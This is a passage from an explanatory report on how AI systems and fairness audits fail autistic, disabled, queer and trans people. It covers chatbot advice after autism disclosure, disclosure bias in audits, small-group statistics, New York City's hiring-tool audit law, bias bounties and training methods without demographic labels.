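| Stick with a favourite instead of trying something new | 42% | 82% | Llama 4 Scout, 24% to 79% |
| Stay home instead of going on a date | 34% | 46% | Llama 4 Scout, 49% to 69% |
| Avoid confronting someone | 36% | 43% | Claude 3.5 Haiku, 35% to 48% |

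On these averages, a user who disclosed being autistic and asked about ten invitations would be advised to decline about seven, compared with three or four for a user who disclosed nothing. The effects were much smaller in the scenarios about confrontation, where GPT-4o mini did not follow the pattern. Disclosure made almost no difference in the scenarios about low intelligence, meanness and honesty.

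DeepSeek-V3 advised confrontation less often when the user disclosed autism (57%, against 67% with no disclosure). Wohn and colleagues link this to the stereotype that autistic people are dangerous, but in their own check, the model advised confrontation more often when the user claimed to be dangerous (69%, against 62% for a calm user). General caution explains the drop better than a belief that the user is dangerous. Across all scenarios, the changes caused by disclosure correlated only weakly with those caused by the stereotypical trait, with average correlations from 0.01 to 0.33 depending on the model.

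Caution does not fully explain the advice either. After disclosure, GPT-4o mini more often advised users to push for an unusual idea in a group project (82%, up from 70%) and to demand that an annoying colleague change a habit (80%, up from 71%).

The experiment forced the models to choose one of two options, and the questions did not come from real autistic users. Newer chatbots, which usually discuss both options at length, may behave differently.

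### Why autistic people disagreed about the advice

The researchers showed 11 autistic adults in the United States some of these results, along with longer answers to the same question with and without a disclosure. The interviewer is also autistic and told the participants so.

Some welcomed the caution. One woman appreciated advice that would not push her into burnout, and another thought it might make her more confident in decisions she was already leaning towards. Several also liked the style of the answers to autistic users, which they found more specific and practical. One man called the ordinary answers "word vomit".

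Others found the advice infantilising. One participant was furious at an answer that discouraged an autistic user from asking someone out, and worried about its effect on the user. Another thought the same answer made some sense. A third objected that the models urged autistic users to hold back and blend in, which would keep them safe without helping them be themselves. The paper's title comes from a man who thought one answer was so cold that it seemed meant for Spock, the unemotional character in *Star Trek*.

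Some of these judgements softened after people read the model's explanations. One woman had assumed the model's reasoning was condescending, but changed her mind when its explanation cited the user's comfort. She may have been right the first time, because a model's stated reasons can be false, as some of GPT-4's were when it marked down CVs that mentioned disability.

Even so, most participants, including some who strongly disliked what they had read, said they would disclose their autism when asking for this kind of advice, and only one said he would not.

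### When is different advice useful?

Few people tell a chatbot they are autistic unless they want it to affect the answer, so a chatbot that ignored the disclosure would also be failing its user. A difference between the answers given with and without the disclosure therefore doesn't by itself show that either is biased. Wohn and colleagues argue that researchers first need to know how autistic people want the answers to differ.

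One useful test would be to add a personal detail that conflicts with the stereotype, such as the user saying they have been looking forward to the drinks all week. Suppose a chatbot then advised 10% of non-disclosing users and 12% of autistic users to decline. That would look like personalisation, because the chatbot would be relying on the diagnosis only when it had no better information. If the figures were 10% and 50%, it would look like stereotyping, because the diagnosis would be outweighing what the user had said. The 2026 study did not run this test, because its prompts disclosed either autism or a trait, never both.

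Evidence about what autistic people prefer would help, but it would not show what to advise any one person. If 60% of autistic people would rather skip the drinks, advising all of them to skip would be wrong for the other 40%. One interviewee complained that this kind of advice "takes a statistic and smears it across everybody". Some of the advice may not be based on any statistic. Wohn and colleagues cite research in which autistic people were about as interested in romance as others but had fewer opportunities, which makes advice to skip a date especially hard to defend.

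Researchers could also ask autistic people to rate pairs of answers without telling them which one followed a disclosure. The 11 interviewees knew which one did, and they saw examples the team had picked to reflect its results, so some may have been looking for stereotypes. Blind ratings would still measure only how the advice feels at the time. Someone may be glad to be told they can stay home on Friday but feel lonelier after a year of doing so, and researchers would need to follow the same people for months to find out.

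Users can run a rough version of the comparison by asking a question twice, with and without the disclosure, as one interviewee recommended. Another preferred to describe the relevant traits without naming the diagnosis. Both methods take extra effort, and they work only if the chatbot has not stored the diagnosis from an earlier conversation.

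## Why do standard fairness tests miss these harms?

Standard fairness tests compare selection rates or error rates between groups, so they need a record of who belongs to which group. Someone who asks a chatbot the same question with and without mentioning autism knows which answer followed the disclosure, but a company testing its own software seldom knows which of its users are autistic. The tests also assume that each group is large and uniform enough to measure, and that treating people fairly means treating them alike. These assumptions often fail for queer, disabled and neurodivergent people.

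### Traits missing from the data

Tomasev, McKee and colleagues at Google's AI company DeepMind argue in *Fairness for Unobserved Characteristics* (2021) that fairness research has made most progress on race and legal gender because datasets usually contain them. They call sexual orientation and gender identity "unobserved characteristics". They say this information can be missing either because nobody thought to ask or because asking would put people in danger or break privacy law. Some traits may also be impossible to measure properly, because people's understanding of their sexuality and gender changes over time and between cultures.

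Adding a question to a form solves only the first of these problems. In a country that punishes homosexuality, an accurate list of gay users would be far more dangerous than a recommendation system that works badly for them.

When a trait is recorded, testing a model on each group separately can reveal serious failures. Tomasev and colleagues cite a model for identifying patients who might benefit from drugs that prevent HIV. It identified 38.6% of future HIV cases overall, but when the researchers checked men and women separately, it had found 46.4% of the cases among men and none among women. If a hospital's records don't show who is trans, nobody can run the same check for trans patients.

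Some developers leave a trait out of the data, hoping this will stop the software from discriminating on it. In *AI Fairness for People with Disabilities* (2018), Shari Trewin, then an accessibility researcher at IBM, shows how this can fail. She imagines 1,000 job applicants taking an online test, five of them using screen readers or magnifiers. If the test works badly with those tools, the five will take longer. A system that treats speed as a sign of skill could then reject all five, and the employer would have no record of what they had in common.

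An auditor could infer the missing trait, but that creates new problems. Researchers have built models that estimate patients' sexual orientation from doctors' notes, and Tomasev and colleagues warn that these could out people who never told their doctor. Using a proxy can also build a stereotype into the test. For example, an auditor who identified gay users by their interest in drag would be measuring how the system treats drag fans rather than gay users.

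### What happens when only some people disclose

Disabled people have good reasons to keep their disability private. Trewin cites a 2018 report that ACT, which runs a US college admissions test, had passed applicants' disability information to colleges and sold it to other organisations. Students sued ACT over this.

Voluntary disclosure can make an audit badly wrong. In this invented example, 100 of an employer's 1,000 applicants are disabled, but only 40 say so.

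| Applicants | Number | Passed | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disabled, disclosed | 40 | 18 | 45% |
| Disabled, not disclosed | 60 | 12 | 20% |
| Not disabled | 900 | 450 | 50% |

Of the 100 disabled applicants, 30 passed, so the true gap is 50% − 30% = 20 percentage points. But the employer's records put the 60 who said nothing in the same group as the non-disabled applicants:

recorded non-disabled pass rate = (12 + 450) ÷ 960 = 48.1%

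measured gap = 48.1% − 45% = 3.1 percentage points

The tool passes the four-fifths rule on the recorded figures (0.45 ÷ 0.481 = 0.94) but fails it on the true ones (0.30 ÷ 0.50 = 0.60).

Most of this error arises because the 40 applicants who disclosed a disability were not typical of disabled applicants. Their small number contributed little. If they had been typical and passed at 30%, the measured gap would have been 18.8 points, close to the true gap. People who disclose may do better than other disabled applicants because they receive extra time or captions, or because their disability carries less stigma.

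The bias can also make the gap look larger than it is. If people disclosed mainly after something had gone wrong, and only 8 of the 40 passed, the measured gap would be about 29 points. An employer that knows nothing about the other 60 can't tell whether its figure is too low or too high.

### Small groups and varied people

Suppose that 50 of Trewin's 1,000 applicants are disabled and the employer wants a shortlist of 20. Demographic parity would then mean one disabled person on the list. If the employer drew the 20 names at random, it would pick no disabled applicants about 35% of the time. Whether the shortlist includes one disabled applicant or none is therefore weak evidence of whether the selection was fair.

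Larger numbers help, but an average can still hide a complete failure. Here is another invented employer:

| Applicants | Number | Passed | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not disabled | 1,000 | 500 | 50% |
| Disabled | 40 | 16 | 40% |
| – Deaf | 8 | 0 | 0% |
| – Other disabilities | 32 | 16 | 50% |

The tool just meets the four-fifths rule, because 0.40 ÷ 0.50 = 0.80. The 10-point gap isn't statistically significant either. The usual test divides the gap by the amount that chance would typically produce, using the overall pass rate of 516 ÷ 1,040 = 0.496:

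z = (0.50 − 0.40) ÷ √[0.496 × 0.504 × (1/1,000 + 1/40)] = 0.10 ÷ 0.081 = 1.24

By convention, a gap counts as statistically significant only if z exceeds 1.96. Even if the tool treated both groups alike, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 21% of the time.

But all eight deaf applicants failed. At a 50% pass rate, the probability of that is

0.5^8 = 1/256, or about 0.4%

The other disabled applicants passed at the same rate as everyone else, so the deaf applicants account for the whole gap. An auditor who had a reason to check deaf applicants separately, such as a complaint about captions, would find strong evidence of a problem.

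An auditor who checked every group would have weaker evidence. With 20 kinds of disability and eight applicants in each, the probability that everyone in at least one group would fail by chance is 1 − (255/256)^20, or 7.5%. A common correction for running 20 tests lowers the significance threshold from 5% to 0.25%, so the deaf applicants' result of 0.4% would no longer be significant. A group of four could never meet even the 5% threshold, because all four would fail by chance 6.25% of the time. Trewin concludes that testing every subgroup is impractical.

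Finer categories would not solve this, because people with the same diagnosis can differ greatly. Trewin quotes a saying from the autism community: "When you've met one person with autism, you've met one person with autism." Disability can also come and go (Whittaker, Alper and colleagues, *Disability, Bias, and AI*, 2019). Someone with multiple sclerosis might truthfully answer "no" to a disability question on an application form in March and need help with the test in May.

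The people a tool fails may not match any recorded category. *Toward Fairness in AI for People with Disabilities* (2019) discusses software that looks for unusual behaviour to catch fraud or spam. If the software relies on how long people take to do a task, it may flag a blind person using a screen reader, a dyslexic person who reads slowly and someone who controls a computer with a single switch. An audit that tested each disability separately might find too few people in any group to reveal the problem.

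### When equal treatment is the problem

Suppose an online test has 60 questions, a 60-minute limit and a pass mark of 45. An applicant who uses a screen reader needs 90 seconds per question, so she has time for only 40. She answers all 40 correctly but fails. Another applicant reaches all 60 questions and passes with 48 correct answers, even though he gets one in five wrong.

Software that gives every applicant 60 minutes disadvantages a disabled applicant who needs 90. A controlled audit that changed only the word "disabled" on her application would find nothing wrong, because the time limit would stay the same. If the software gave her the extra 30 minutes, an audit that looked only for differences in treatment would count them as a disparity.

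Another standard approach, individual fairness, requires similar people to get similar results. This avoids the need to record anyone's disability, but someone has to define "similar". Trewin warns that the definition can be biased if it includes something that disability affects, such as the time taken. A definition based on raw scores would match the applicant with 40 correct answers to people who knew less than she did.

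Comparing pass rates could reveal that a time limit disadvantages screen-reader users, if enough of them took the test. But an employer could close the gap by lowering the pass mark for everyone who reports a disability. That would also help people who had no trouble with the time limit, and it would not give a deaf applicant captions. Much of D.K.'s complaint against Intuit and HireVue is about captions, and comparing pass rates could not show whether she had a fair chance to understand the questions.

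In *How Could Equality and Data Protection Law Shape AI Fairness*, Binns and Kirkham (2021) argue from UK law that disability needs a fundamentally different approach from other traits. For most traits, the law forbids treating someone worse because of the trait. It also forbids rules that put a group at a disadvantage, unless they are a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. For disability, it adds a duty to make reasonable adjustments, which often means treating the disabled person differently.

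Software can make that duty harder to meet. Binns and Kirkham note that equality law may in practice require a system to take someone's disability into account, while data protection law restricts the use of that information. They also point out that people can prove indirect discrimination without statistics. That matters for someone with a rare condition, who may never find enough similar applicants to calculate a rate.

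Queer people are usually asking for equal treatment. The owners of a gay bar, for example, want Instagram to judge their flyer by the same standards as any other bar's. But sometimes treating everyone the same causes the harm, as when Uber's identity check compared every driver with an earlier photograph and locked out trans drivers whose faces had changed.

### Equal error rates in the wrong task

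A gender classifier could satisfy equalised odds by making the same share of mistakes for men and women, yet still mislabel every non-binary person. *What is the Point of Fairness?* (Bennett and Keyes, 2019), an essay about systems meant to help disabled people, describes the same problem when the categories come from a biased source.

One of the essay's two cases is software that diagnoses autism from children's facial expressions and movements. Developers train it on children who already have a diagnosis, but doctors have tended to overlook autistic girls and autistic children from ethnic minorities. Suppose, as an invented example, that a tool flags 90% of the diagnosed children and nobody else:

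| | Boys | Girls |
|---|---|---|
| Autistic children | 100 | 100 |
| Diagnosed by doctors | 80 | 40 |
| Flagged by the tool | 72 | 36 |
| Share of diagnosed children flagged | 90% | 90% |
| Share of autistic children flagged | 72% | 36% |

Measured against the diagnoses, the tool has the same true positive rate for boys and girls and no false positives, so it meets equalised odds. But it misses 64 of the autistic girls and 28 of the autistic boys. A parent might take a negative result as objective proof that a daughter is not autistic.

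A more varied set of children, with more careful diagnoses, would reduce this error. Bennett and Keyes argue that a more serious problem would remain, because the tool would strengthen the idea that only a formal diagnosis makes someone autistic and would give patients even less say. They also question whether an earlier diagnosis is always better, since it can expose a child to harmful therapies and to the belief that an autistic life is not worth living.

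Bennett and Keyes's second case is software that describes the world to blind people. Such systems have often failed to recognise household objects from poorer and non-Western homes, and better data could reduce these failures. But they worry that people will trust the software over a blind person's own judgement, and that its usefulness to blind people will make face recognition and other surveillance easier to defend.

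The essay's general argument draws on the work of Anna Lauren Hoffmann, a critic of fairness research. Fairness tests need clearly defined traits and tend to cover one identity at a time. They also measure disadvantage in one setting, such as a job application, although the same person may face it at school, at the doctor's and at work. Wang and colleagues call this a structural critique, which concerns who holds power over whom, and distinguish it from a fairness critique, which concerns whether results differ between groups.

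The argument is stronger for some tools than for others. It clearly applies to a classifier that guesses sexual orientation, since making it equally accurate for every ethnic group would only endanger more people. It is harder to judge for diagnostic tools, because some families want an early answer and a diagnosis often decides who gets support at school. The essay offers no new data on whether early diagnosis does more harm than good. Many blind people choose to use description apps and would benefit from fewer mistakes. Bennett and Keyes accept that applying fairness is better than doing nothing, but they call putting it at the centre of the debate "highly dangerous".

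### When every part passes and the whole system fails

Hiring usually has several stages, and Tomasev and colleagues argue that measuring each part separately can't make the whole process fair. Suppose non-disabled applicants pass each of three stages at 50% and disabled applicants at 45%. Every stage has a ratio of 0.90 and meets the four-fifths rule. For the whole process, the rates are

non-disabled: 0.50 × 0.50 × 0.50 = 12.5%

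disabled: 0.45 × 0.45 × 0.45 = 9.1%

ratio: 9.1 ÷ 12.5 = 0.73

The process as a whole fails the rule, but nobody will notice if a different company tests each stage.

Parts of a system can also combine to produce a harm that none of them causes alone. Sharma and Molamohammadi (2026), in *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution*, give the example of a résumé parser, which turns a CV into a list of jobs and dates. The parser may show no bias by itself but contribute to discrimination once an employer connects it to a particular ranking system and cut-off.

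For instance, a résumé parser might miss one job in 20 for all applicants, and the ranking system might accept one employment gap but reject two. If the parser misses a job, an applicant with an unbroken career can still be accepted, but someone who spent a year on medical leave now appears to have two gaps and is rejected. A test that compares the parser's error rates would not detect this difference.

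The employer often can't inspect the vendor's software, and the vendor can't see how the employer has set it up. Sharma and Molamohammadi conclude that even if all the companies cooperated, no single one would know enough to audit the complete system.

Appeals can also create a gap between groups that a test of the classifier would miss. Suppose a platform wrongly removes 1% of trans users' posts and 1% of everyone else's, and users appeal every one of these removals. If the appeal form requires identification that matches the account name, trans users whose documents show an old name may fail at that step. If 40% of trans users' appeals succeed and 80% of other users' do, 0.6% of trans users' posts stay wrongly removed, compared with 0.2% of everyone else's.

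### New York City's mandatory bias audit

The best-known legal requirement to test hiring software for bias is New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021*, which the city has enforced since July 2023. Employers may not use an automated tool to screen applicants or candidates for promotion unless an independent auditor has tested it within the past year. They must also publish a summary of the results and notify applicants who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool.

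The audit covers sex, race and ethnicity, and combinations of these. It does not cover disability, sexual orientation or gender identity, although the city's Commission on Human Rights reports in its *Legal Enforcement Guidance on Discrimination on the Basis of Disability* that about a million New Yorkers are disabled. For each category, the auditor calculates

impact ratio = selection rate of the category ÷ selection rate of the most selected category

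If the tool gives scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each category that scores above the median. This can miss a gap among the highest scorers. Two groups might be equally likely to score above the median, but an employer that interviews only the top-scoring 5% could still choose almost entirely from one of them.

The impact ratio is unstable for small groups. In the sample audit in the city's rules, a tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, for an impact ratio of 0.79. If it had selected one more, the ratio would have been 0.90.

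Auditors may leave out any category that makes up less than 2% of the data, as long as they explain why and report its numbers. They must also leave out people whose sex or race is unknown and state how many there were. The sample audit lists only "male" and "female", so a non-binary applicant would presumably count as unknown. The city forbids auditors to infer missing information, which protects applicants' privacy but leaves the data incomplete.

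Suppose a deaf applicant fails a video interview because speech-recognition software mistranscribed her answers. The audit has no disability category, so it can't show whether deaf applicants fail more often. Even if the city added a category for deaf people, the auditor could exclude it if they made up less than 2% of applicants. The rules also don't count transcription as a decision tool, so the software needs no audit of its own.

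Employers have considerable room to avoid the audit. The law covers a score only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives an interview slightly more weight than the score needs no audit. If an audit finds a large disparity, the law does not require the employer to act on it, although other laws against discrimination still apply. Employers must tell applicants how to ask for an accommodation or another way of applying, but the rules don't require them to offer another way.

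Sharma and Molamohammadi cite research in which only 5% of employers had posted an audit. Many of the others may not use a tool that the law covers, so they may not have broken it, but outsiders can't tell which employers use one. In another study they cite, researchers examined 116 audits and found widespread under-reporting, including missing demographic data and unclear methods.

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller called the department's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). DCWP had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations in the same set. The staff also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's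 helpline, and 75% never reached DCWP. Hoodline (2026) reported that the department had received only two complaints about such tools in the period the staff examined. DCWP agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

Enforcement may now become stricter, but none of the recent changes add disability to the audit. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that DCWP has a larger budget, more staff and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, with a record of aggressive enforcement. The law firm advises companies to list the hiring tools they use. Fines run up to $1,500 per violation, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* also orders a study of how automated employment tools affect workers.

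Disabled applicants can still complain to the city's Commission on Human Rights, which updated its disability guidance in January 2026 to address how AI can disadvantage disabled workers (Cullen, 2026, *AI, Telework Highlighted In NYC's New Disability Bias Manual*). But an applicant must first suspect discrimination, and the published audit won't help her do that.

The city borrowed the audit's categories from a federal workforce report that the EEOC voted in July 2026 to end. If that decision becomes final, the city may have to write its own list.

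### Why keep the standard metrics?

New York's law also shows why regulators like simple ratios. An inspector can check whether an employer calculated an impact ratio correctly, and an employer can compare two vendors that use the same formula. A rule requiring companies to build "just" software would be much harder to enforce. Data & Society's *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* described the law as one of the first in the world to require an independent bias audit of any algorithmic system.

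The metrics also detect large gaps, even in small groups. If only 4 of the 40 disabled applicants in the earlier example had passed, against half of everyone else, the impact ratio would have been 0.20. A result that bad would happen by chance less than once in ten million tries. An auditor could see that something was wrong without knowing which disabilities were involved.

Publishing evidence that software works worse for some groups can lead a company to fix it. After Gender Shades found that face software made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women, IBM balanced its training data and reported cutting the disparity about tenfold, as Trewin notes. But in the 2019 audit, IBM's service still mislabelled every photograph tagged as non-binary.

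Disparate impact cases also usually depend on group comparisons. Burrows defends disparate impact law as one of the few existing ways to hold employers accountable for automated decisions. The law firm Ogletree Deakins says employers that ignore a bad audit in New York face a greater risk since the state amended its human rights law.

A bad result on these metrics therefore deserves attention, which is the strongest argument for using them. A good result is much less informative, especially about people the audit did not count. Vendors have an incentive to blur that difference, and Sharma and Molamohammadi note that vendors may emphasise measures such as the four-fifths rule when promoting their products.

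### What would better data fix?

More data would help most with small groups. With 40 disabled and 1,000 non-disabled applicants, an audit would detect a true gap of 10 percentage points only about 23% of the time. If five similar employers combined their records, they would have 200 disabled and 5,000 non-disabled applicants, and the chance of detecting the gap would rise to about 80%. The combined records might also include 40 deaf applicants, compared with eight at a single employer.

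New York already lets employers pool their records for an audit, even if they are hiring for different kinds of jobs. Pooling gives the audit a larger sample but can hide a problem at one company. If four employers provide captions and the fifth doesn't, the combined pass rate for deaf applicants may look only slightly low.

If more disabled applicants trusted the employer enough to answer questions about disability, the group recorded as disabled would be more representative. Some people would still refuse, and others would not know how to answer, such as someone who suspects they are autistic but has no diagnosis. Collecting more data would also mean that more could be leaked or misused, and for queer people in hostile countries that risk could easily outweigh the benefit of a more accurate audit.

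Linking the records from each stage of a hiring process would show whether small gaps add up. The obstacle is mostly legal and commercial. Job sites such as LinkedIn and Indeed hold applicant data that auditors need, and Sharma and Molamohammadi point out that these companies have no obligation to share it.

Better data could show how many people the time limit excludes, but the employer would still have to change the test to give the screen-reader user another 30 minutes. Better data also would not settle whether a camera should be used to diagnose autism or guess who is gay. Those decisions depend on what the people photographed stand to gain or lose, and a tool can harm every group even if it treats them all equally.

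## Which methods find or reduce these harms, and at what cost?

Researchers who have no records of who belongs to which group can ask the affected people what goes wrong, as the German WinoQueer team did to learn which insults to test. Some queer researchers want the community to run the evaluation and to be able to decide that a tool should not exist.

### What Queer in AI does

Queer in AI is a volunteer organisation that grew out of an informal meeting at a machine-learning conference in 2017. Its organisers report in *Queer In AI* that it had about 870 members in more than 47 countries by 2023 (Ovalle, Subramonian and colleagues, 2023).

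Most of its work changes how the research field operates. When conferences moved online during the pandemic, organisers noticed that some chat software blocked words such as "queer" and "lesbian". They worked with many conferences on such problems and wrote a guide for others. They also built a tool that checks a paper's references against online databases and flags authors cited under an old name, because such citations can out trans researchers. The Association for Computational Linguistics now uses the tool when preparing papers for publication. Comparing selection rates would not have revealed either problem.

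There is less evidence of wider effects. Ovalle and colleagues say the conference guide has seen "relatively modest adoption". The group has also paid graduate-school application costs for 160 people. The 46 who answered a feedback survey reported applying to about six more programmes on average as a result. Having more queer researchers may lead to better software, but the paper does not test that.

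Queer in AI spent $100,658 in 2022. Companies provided $78,000 (81%) of its roughly $96,700 income, and some of them build systems that its members criticise. It dropped Google as a sponsor in 2021 over ethical concerns and lost $20,000 a year. Most organisers work unpaid, and some have described exhaustion and anxiety. Its loose structure is hardest on disabled and neurodivergent members, even though the group is committed to including them.

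### Bias bounties

In a bias bounty, a company invites the public to look for biased or offensive output and scores each submission against its own rubric. Twitter ran one in 2021 for the software that cropped users' pictures. Some Queer in AI members took part and thought the rubric missed common harms to queer people.

Dennler, Ovalle and colleagues held a workshop the next year at FAccT, an academic conference on fairness in computing, and describe it in *Bound by the Bounty* (2023). Nine volunteer teams of about three to five people each spent a three-hour session redesigning bounties. The table shows how many teams raised each main concern.

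| Concern | Teams out of 9 |
|---|---|
| Systems misrepresent people's identities | 7 |
| Using AI or joining a bounty carries risks | 6 |
| Data collection excludes queer people | 5 |
| Platforms censor queer users | 4 |
| Bounties may not work | 3 |
| People without technical skills cannot easily take part | 3 |
| Companies own the bounties and have poor incentives | 2 |

Standard audits would be unlikely to cover some of the harms the teams described. One team pointed out that lenders may treat transition surgery as elective, which makes it harder to get a loan for the surgery than for a car. Another said that content filters miss slurs used only by small hate groups. The teams drew these examples from their discussions and experience, so the examples still need to be tested.

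Participants also worried that bounties would undervalue queer harms if the rubric counted how many users a fault affects. Suppose trans people make up 1% of a platform's users and a fault outs one in ten of them, or 0.1% of all users. A fault that crops pictures badly for 2% of users would score 20 times higher, even though people who are outed can lose their homes or jobs.

People who report a harm risk outing themselves, and bounty hunters have to look for output that abuses people like them. One team wanted local youth centres to hold the data and technology companies to supply only the tools. Participants also wanted affected communities to be able to veto a system, whereas an ordinary bounty only collects faults for the company to fix. They still saw some value in bounties, because developers can't foresee every problem before release.

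The participants were English-speaking conference attendees with technical knowledge, and Dennler and colleagues acknowledge that other queer people may think differently. The workshop recorded what this group wanted but did not test whether a community-owned bounty would find more harms. A company and a community group could test this by running separate bounties on the same system and comparing the results.

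### Training without group labels

Developers can also try to protect a group without knowing who belongs to it. Ordinary training minimises the model's average error, or loss, across all examples. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) instead minimises the loss on the part of the data where the model does worst. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (2018) proposed using DRO for fairness and compared the idea to the philosopher John Rawls's concern for the worst-off members of society.

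A simple version appears in *Alpha and Prejudice* (2024). The developer chooses α, the smallest share of the data that a group worth protecting might make up. With N examples, the quantity to minimise is

worst-case loss = sum of the N × α largest losses ÷ (N × α)

This is the average of the highest losses in the whole dataset, so no group of at least N × α people can have a higher average loss. Lowering it therefore lowers the maximum possible average loss for every such group, whether its members are dyslexic, trans or share a trait that nobody recorded.

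This invented example has ten speakers and two speech recognisers. The loss is the share of words the software gets wrong, and α is 0.2, so the worst-case loss covers two speakers.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Eight fluent speakers | 5% | 12% |
| Two speakers who stutter | 60% | 35% |
| Average loss | 16.0% | 16.6% |
| Worst-case loss | 60% | 35% |

Ordinary training would select model A, while distributionally robust optimization (DRO) would select model B, without any record of who stutters. Model B works better for people who stutter but more than doubles the error rate for fluent speakers.

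DRO's main weakness is that the worst-off part of the data may be noise. Suppose someone attached the wrong transcripts to two of the fluent speakers' recordings. Both models would appear to get every word wrong for those two, so each would have a worst-case loss of 100%, and DRO would not favor model B. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* acknowledges that bad data can look just like a minority group, so developers can't safely solve this by deleting outliers.

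Choosing α is difficult too. Five of Trewin's 1,000 test-takers use screen readers. If α is 10%, the worst-case loss covers 100 people, so complete failure for those five would raise it by at most five percentage points. If α is 0.5%, it covers only five people, and five faulty records could displace all the screen-reader users.

*Fairness without Demographics through Learning Graph of Gradients* (2024) describes several ways to improve fairness without demographic data. In adversarial reweighting, a second model gives more weight to examples the first model gets wrong, on the assumption that group membership is reflected in the rest of the data. Other methods predict a stand-in for each person's group and then apply ordinary fairness techniques, which reintroduces the danger of inferring who is gay or disabled.

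All these methods also inherit any bias in the labels the model learns to predict, such as managers' ratings. A developer who wants to know whether DRO helped autistic people still has to find out who is autistic.

### Letting people correct the label

Quaresmini and Zanotti propose that gender-recognition software ask people whether it got their gender right. The software analyses a photograph, shows its guess and gives the person five seconds to type "man", "woman" or "non-binary". The correction is final, and if the person does nothing, the software keeps its guess.

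The training data contain only men and women, so the software's first guess is wrong for every non-binary person. Quaresmini and Zanotti hope to improve its guesses with photographs and corrections from users who agree to share them. They have built a prototype but report no trial with users.

The five-second limit could exclude people who type with a switch or listen to a screen reader. In the published procedure, the software ignores any answer that isn't on its list, so an agender person who typed "agender" would keep the wrong label. Developers could easily add words to the list and allow more time, but some people reject gender labels altogether, and Quaresmini and Zanotti accept that their method can't classify them correctly.

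A company could ask people their gender instead of having software guess it. Quaresmini and Zanotti anticipate this objection and concede that their method makes the software slower and less automatic. They answer that companies already use gender recognition widely, that a ban may not be feasible, and that corrections could produce better data. But a company willing to wait for a correction could ask first and misgender nobody, so their method makes most sense where a company insists on guessing.

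They would also forbid using the result to decide who gets a service or benefit. This would rule out the Berlin ticket discount and remove most reasons to lie. The people the software misgenders would still have to correct it, which Quaresmini and Zanotti say may itself be unjust. In a Canadian survey they cite, 59% of non-binary participants said people misgendered them every day, so many would have to correct a phone as well as other people.

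### Changing the procedure

An employer can offer another way to take an assessment, such as written answers instead of a video interview. The best evidence for such changes comes from exams. In a 2005 review, Stephen Sireci, Stanley Scarpati and Shuhong Li found that extra time tended to raise all students' scores, but raised disabled students' more. This supports extra time as an accommodation, and also suggests that time limits lower the scores of many students who have no right to one.

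Haimson (2025), in *Transgender, nonbinary and disabled people more likely to view AI negatively*, recommends that employers and health services say when they use AI and let people opt out without penalty. If only disabled applicants can opt out, doing so reveals a disability. Letting everyone opt out avoids this but costs more. The employer would also need to check that applicants who opt out don't wait longer or get fewer offers.

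Human review has a mixed record. Hotline staff in Allegheny County roughly halved the racial gap that the screening tool alone would have produced, but most instructors at the University of Iowa never opened their proctoring results. Reviewers can also overturn correct results. Quaresmini and Zanotti describe Giggle, an Australian app for women that used gender recognition to admit members. The software accepted Roxanne Tickle, a trans woman, but a few months later a person reviewed her photograph, classed her as a man and blocked her. She sued in 2022. A federal court ruled in 2024 that Giggle had indirectly discriminated against her, and Giggle appealed.

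An employer can also require proof that a test measures what the job needs. This doesn't depend on anyone disclosing a disability. If the job doesn't require speed, the employer can drop the time limit for everyone, including applicants who don't know they are dyslexic. When HireVue stopped analysing faces in 2021, it said the visual analysis added little to its predictions, but public criticism may also have influenced the decision.

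Queer in AI members think the only adequate remedy for some tools is not to build them. In *Rebuilding Trust*, Ashwin, Agnew and colleagues (2021) argue that consulting queer people could not make a detector of sexual orientation acceptable, because its premise is wrong and governments could use it to persecute people. They say the same of software that detects whether someone is trans or non-binary.

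Not building a tool prevents the harm it would do. Microsoft's face service no longer returns a gender label, so it can't misgender anyone through one. The overall effect, though, depends on what replaces the tool. One workshop team asked whether employers should use algorithms in hiring at all, and Dennler and colleagues respond that existing processes may be harmful too. Human recruiters penalise disabled applicants heavily, so abandoning a hiring tool could leave some of these applicants worse off.

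It is also unclear who would exercise a community veto. Autistic people disagreed about chatbot advice, and blind people might disagree about an app that describes faces. Ovalle and colleagues themselves say no group of queer people can represent the whole community, and Queer in AI stopped having a president partly for that reason. A veto would work best for tools that almost nobody in the affected group wants, such as sexual-orientation detectors.

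### What collecting data costs

People who share data about themselves can lose control of it. Workshop participants cited the dating app Grindr, which had shared users' HIV status with outside companies. Even a request for proof can deter people. About 10% of the Queer in AI grant recipients who answered its survey named fear of outing themselves as a problem with universities' own fee waivers. In countries that criminalise queerness, being outed can lead to prison or violence.

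Removing names doesn't always protect people with rare conditions. Suppose a condition affects one person in 10,000 and a town has 50,000 residents:

expected residents with the condition = 50,000 ÷ 10,000 = 5

If an audit includes five people with a particular condition and splits its results by sex and five age bands, it has ten categories for them, with an average of half a person in each. A line about a woman in her thirties with that condition who failed a test would probably identify her to anyone who knew her. Recordings of unusual speech carry a similar risk, because the voice may be recognisable.

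Queer in AI withholds exact figures in its published survey tables when fewer than four people gave an answer. If an employer used the same rule, auditors could not report that all three applicants who used sign language interpreters had failed. The rule protects small groups but hides some of the harms that auditors most need to find.

Collecting data also takes work, and affected people often do it unpaid. *Harms of Gender Exclusivity and Challenges in Non-Binary Representation in Language Technologies* (2021) surveyed 19 non-binary people who knew about AI, without offering them payment. Ashwin and colleagues want researchers to compensate participants and tell them beforehand how their data might be used.

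Relying on volunteers also narrows the evidence. *MisgenderMender* (2024), which asked 33 gender-diverse people what software should do about misgendering, recruited partly through Queer in AI. Some researchers worked on more than one of the bounty study, the 2021 survey and Queer in AI's accounts of itself. When these sources agree, it may partly be because they draw on the views of one small, highly educated circle. Paying participants could bring in people who can't afford to volunteer.

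### How trans, non-binary and disabled people view AI

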